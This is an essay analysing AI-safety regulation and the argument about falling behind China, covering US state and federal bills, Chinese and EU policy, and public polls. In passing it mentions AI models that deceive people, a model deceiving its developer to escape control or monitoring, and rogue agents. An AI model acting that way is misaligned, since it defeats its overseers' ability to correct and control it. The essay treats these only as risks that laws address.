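The most practical argument for speed is that defenders need the best models as early as possible. A government can largely solve this problem by giving them access while a model is still being tested, much as Trump's June 2026 order does on a voluntary basis. The delay would then harm only the defenders left out of the scheme, but there would be many of them, because no scheme can include every hospital and town council. The law should therefore also let the government shorten the wait when a rival releases an equally powerful model. Sometimes defenders lack something other than a better model. Services Australia, for example, took five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had already described to it.

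Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, more ambitiously, that a country should build up a lead now so that it can use it for safety later. He wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it on extra alignment work when AI was improving fastest. There is a good reason to wait, since researchers may learn more from the systems that are actually dangerous than from today's, and by then AI could do much of the safety research. On this view, using up two months of the lead to test today's models would waste it.

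Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and still can't fix them, so what they lack is understanding. That reply isn't strong, because studying more advanced models might be how they get it. His example of the 1975 Asilomar conference is more helpful. Biologists who had paused some genetic engineering experiments agreed there to resume them with precautions that matched the danger. Research then flourished, which suggests that regulation and frontier research can coexist, although those biologists weren't worried that a hostile power would use the pause to get ahead of them.

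The invented numbers give a rough way to judge Aschenbrenner's plan. Testing now saves 2 units over two months, or 1 unit a month. Keeping a month in reserve is better only if it will save more than 1 unit when the country uses it. If there is only an even chance that the lead will last and leaders will agree to use it, the reserved month must save more than 2 units when used. That is possible, since an accident with a much more powerful system could cause a loss of far more than 100 units.

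The argument is weakest in assuming that whoever is ahead would use the lead to slow down. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a few weeks. But Trump declined to slow down even while saying that the United States was ahead "by a lot". A president who expects a small lead to become permanent will find it harder to stop as the race nears its end. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then either accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than Washington could bear. When it did slow down, the government would also need experienced inspectors and reliable tests, which it can't get without practice.

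A leader could instead use its advantage to persuade a rival to cooperate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow, so a longer lead isn't always better even for this purpose.

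The hardest argument to answer is that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI might be worse than an accident. A country that can recover from a blackout might never recover from a foreign dictatorship that used superintelligence to watch and control everyone. Suppose that outcome would do 300 units of harm, three times as much as the disaster in the original example. Even ignoring the other harms of delay, the law's 2-unit benefit disappears if waiting two months makes that outcome at least two-thirds of a percentage point more likely. Someone who thinks that small leads soon become permanent could reasonably believe that waiting raises the risk that much.

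Abiri answers that developing the technology first won't keep it out of authoritarian hands, because models leak. He overstates his evidence by saying that Llama-3 leaked within days, since the 2023 article he cites is about Meta's original LLaMA model. Still, training a model first doesn't stop a rival from stealing it, so a law that makes developers protect their models may do more to keep them from rivals than an extra month of speed. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in America.

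The argument also raises the estimated harm of only one outcome, foreign domination. If AI is powerful enough to make a foreign dictatorship permanent, losing control of AI could be permanent too, and should be rated at least as harmful. If both outcomes are rated at 300 units, the tests prevent 6 units of expected harm instead of 2, and the delay would have to raise the chance of foreign domination by more than 2 percentage points to outweigh that benefit. That is still possible, but a supporter of speed would have to explain how a two-month delay could make that much difference when the lead is longer than two months.

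## Which counterarguments have changed laws and policies

Lawmakers who have kept or added safety obligations since 2025 did so mostly because of simpler arguments, and seldom because they had weighed months of lead over China against the risk of a disaster. The argument with the clearest effect in Washington, which isn't about China, is that states must be free to protect their residents.

### Brakes and accelerators

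Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, gave the best-known version of the argument that safety lets a country go faster. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver on a highway can't step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Concordia AI reports that he also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely and obvious danger that people ignore. Top Chinese officials rarely apply that label to a particular risk, and its use in finance has tended to coincide with government action.

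AI safety did appear in more official Chinese texts within weeks. On 25 February the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI safety with animal epidemics and financial anomalies among the risks to monitor. Three days later Xi told the Politburo that AI safety was part of national security. But Ding is unlikely to have prompted either, because the party had already linked AI safety to national security in a resolution of July 2024, and an emergency plan takes a government more than five weeks to write. He was explaining an existing policy to foreigners. That policy required little of developers, and in March the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI that year.

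American versions of this counterargument are usually tied to a bill. In endorsements published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, the head of the group Fathom, said the FRONTIER Act "shows we can move fast and still get this right". The most literal version is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Neither bill has passed.

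In Europe, the counterargument is that people will trust AI and use it more if the law makes it safe. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Margrethe Vestager, then its executive vice president, said that trust in AI was "a must, not a nice to have". This argument helped produce the Act, but the Commission later proposed delaying much of it.

One weakness of comparing regulation to brakes is that the comparison doesn't indicate how strict regulation should be, so an official can use it to defend either a strict law or no new law. Yao Xu, a researcher interviewed in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), believes that regulation can promote innovation because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He nevertheless opposes a comprehensive AI law for China and calls the EU's trouble with its high-risk rules a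 cautionary example.

### Zhou Hui's safety valve

In an academic journal in late 2025, Zhou Hui, who led work on the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, rejected the idea that China can "develop first, regulate later" and called for one law to cover AI systems from design to retirement. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he said China should then create a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises his argument.

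Some people close to China's security services already held a view similar to the first idea. In December 2024 an official at a research centre of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to those services, wrote in an essay that "development first, governance later" was untenable. The essay also listed developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks to national security. The official therefore accepted premise 1 of the falling-behind argument but did not conclude that China should loosen its rules.

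The safety valve has had less influence. It doesn't seem to appear in any official text, although Xi's July 2026 speech did call for emergency response systems. It also depends on a comprehensive AI law, and Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars don't agree that the country needs one now. A November 2025 report by CAICT, the state think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it wasn't likely soon, even though it would be very severe.

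A written legal power to stop dangerous AI training runs might not change much in practice. Chinese officials stopped Ant Group's stock market listing without an AI law, and could probably stop a training run too. The law would mainly help by setting out when they should step in and by making someone responsible for monitoring training runs.

### The states win in the Senate

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Supporters had said the moratorium would help the United States stay ahead of China. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

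The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had rewritten the clause for the Senate, also voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Two days earlier he had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The moratorium would have lasted five years and spared some state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn cared about both issues, and Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. She then decided the exemptions were too weak and abandoned the deal. She said "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed protections of its own.

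She joined Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in proposing the amendment that removed the clause. Democrats opposed the moratorium because it would have suspended consumer protections and put their states' broadband money at risk. Republicans had heard objections from state officials in their own party. Seventeen Republican governors had written to congressional leaders asking them to drop the moratorium, as had 40 attorneys general from both parties.

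Hardly any of this challenged the argument about China. Blackburn herself is hawkish on China. Senators could believe that the race mattered and still see no reason to suspend a law protecting children or country singers. The vote is good evidence that a concrete interest can outweigh the falling-behind argument, but it gives little reason to think senators had stopped believing that argument.

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and failed again. The states' argument then changed a federal bill step by step. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, the draft that would have displaced state laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its focus on catastrophic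 risk but told reporters that it "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards" (ArcaMax). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the pre-emption.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced their next attempt, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, presents the Act's narrower pre-emption as an answer to the critics. States could still regulate how people use AI, but couldn't impose new duties on frontier developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan dropped that limit too. Her revised version would make federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband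 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The change may have lost Obernolte's support, because he has not formally joined the new version. It was also a defeat for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had campaigned for one national rulebook. The group's main figure is an estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. This estimate is part of the argument about growth and relies on the association's own assumptions.

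### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that would have required developers to test their models and keep the ability to shut them down, and would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing partly that the federal government should handle risks to national security. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, later introduced another frontier safety bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

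The new law has no shutdown requirement and no special liability for disasters. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The law also protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

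New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators promised to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Starting in January 2027, developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them.

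Hochul signed the act about a week after Trump issued his order against state AI laws, and presented it as setting a common benchmark with California's law. A shared benchmark partly answers the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Both laws survived Trump's order, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade association had asked for a veto.

Federal legislators copied the state laws in the Great American AI Act, which would have made developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks, much as California does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts and finds that they differ mainly in their definitions. For example, the federal draft didn't require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. *Toward a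 Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

The states kept their freedom to legislate but used it cautiously. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the move from liability to transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047. The people who warned that rules would slow developers lost the votes on SB 53 and RAISE, but they strongly influenced what those laws require.

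### Unsafe AI as the security threat

Despite years of papers, the argument that unsafe AI is itself a danger to the nation won little support in the Trump administration until Anthropic announced Mythos. Bullock describes a remarkable shift after that among senior officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns.

The White House then produced two voluntary schemes, the June testing order and the September accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's new task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Besides hiring an auditor, each company in the accord is due to form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Dates for control standards and board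 reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Members of Congress wanted legal duties for AI companies. California senator Schiff pointed to developers losing control of rogue agents and warned of disruption to "our economy, national security and everyday lives" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). That same week in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

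Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the bills had reached the House floor for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus in Congress partly to Trump's opposition.

By early December the main proposals on frontier AI were these:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
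|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Trahan | Independent organisations check models; the government can block dangerous ones; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December | Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations do the checking |
| SAFE AI Act, draft text of 2 December | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators test models before internal or public use; models must meet federal standards; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others |
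| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September | Sanders and Casar | Bans superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pauses advanced development; creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

None of these bills is law. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will have a majority in the House.

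The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the first three. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would let the government's testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time given how fast models are improving.

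Supporters describe these bills in the same national security terms as the falling-behind argument. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that Americans worry about AI "threatening public safety, critical infrastructure, national security". *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026) also cites cyberattacks and national security in its account of Beyer's campaign for legislation. This language helps legislators who fear China support a safety bill without changing their minds about the AI race.

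Justifying AI safety rules on national security grounds has drawbacks. An official who thinks only about security will notice a model that hacks banks sooner than one that treats job applicants unfairly. This justification also gives governments a reason to put intelligence agencies in charge, as Trump did when he chose the director of national intelligence to lead his task force. Hawks can also argue that if a model is dangerous enough to threaten the country, that is a reason to get it before China does.

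### What opponents of the Omnibus saved

European critics of the Digital Omnibus mostly argued that it would weaken fundamental rights. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions asked the Commission to halt it, warning that the whole package, including its changes to privacy law, would be "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The Commission published its proposal days later.

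The EU's data protection authorities had more success by making narrower requests. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they accepted the aim of simplifying the AI Act but objected to particular cuts. They wanted the Act to keep companies' registration and staff-training duties, and to let companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, only when strictly necessary to detect bias.

Lawmakers agreed to all three, though they weakened the training duty. The duties on general-purpose models also stayed the same, but not because of the critics, since the Commission hadn't proposed to remove them. Nobody managed to stop the delay to the high-risk rules.

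Around the turn of the year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexual images of real women, and some of children. Legislators responded by amending the law to ban AI that makes such images. As in the American fight over the moratorium, harm to identifiable people, especially children, moved politicians who were otherwise trying to cut regulation.

### Polls on safety and speed

Few polls ask people to choose between AI safety rules and speed, but Gallup did in April and May 2025, when it surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing those rules. Eighty percent, including majorities of both parties, chose the rules, and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup partnered on the survey with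 the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his commission on AI and national security, so the result doesn't come from a group hostile to the idea of an AI race.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that superhuman AI shouldn't be built until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never be built. Only 5 percent wanted fast development with little regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of about 2,300 adults in Britain, 87 percent said they would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. ControlAI paid for that poll, and the question didn't mention any cost.

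Two more recent polls asked only about pace. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) covers a different poll that month, in which half of voters said "too fast". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) describes another recent poll, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

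None of the choices in these polls included the possibility that China would get ahead, which is the central concern of the falling-behind argument. AP-NORC came closest, with separate questions about priorities. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. That suggests the public wouldn't give up much safety to compete with China, but the poll didn't ask people to choose between the two.

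Public opinion alone hasn't been enough to pass a law. Gallup finished its survey weeks before the House voted for the moratorium. But politicians are now paying attention. In December 2026 Moran, the co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, told fellow Republicans that to win in 2028 they should offer safeguards that still let America move fast.

### Why calls for a pause have failed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.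 Protesters marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026 to demand a pause. By September the heads of leading American developers also wanted a slowdown, but Trump refused because of China.

The clause on the pace of development in the SAFE AI draft is the clearest sign of these campaigns' influence on a proposal with Republican support. Casar has turned to a narrower measure than a general ban. In November, according to the magazine *Reason*, he said his priority for the next Congress was a ban on AI that builds better AI.

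Arguments that the US and China should both show restraint have produced little more than talks and a channel for communicating about incidents. The academic argument that a lead in AI disappears too quickly to be worth protecting has had even less visible effect. Sponsors of safety bills promise to keep America ahead, and hardly any say being ahead doesn't matter.

Lobbying can explain only part of this pattern. Companies accept laws like SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and oppose any that would stop a release. That fits the veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of the RAISE Act. But it doesn't explain why companies lost on the moratorium, which OpenAI and much of the industry wanted in some form, or why Trump turned down a slowdown that several company leaders had asked for.

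The counterarguments that worked had supporters with power of their own, such as governors and members of the European Parliament. They usually concerned a harm that had already happened or a model that already existed. A politician could also accept them and still believe that falling behind is dangerous. To support a pause, the same politician would have to bet that China will stop as well. Premise 3 is strongest against a pause, so the campaigns for one may have failed partly on the merits.
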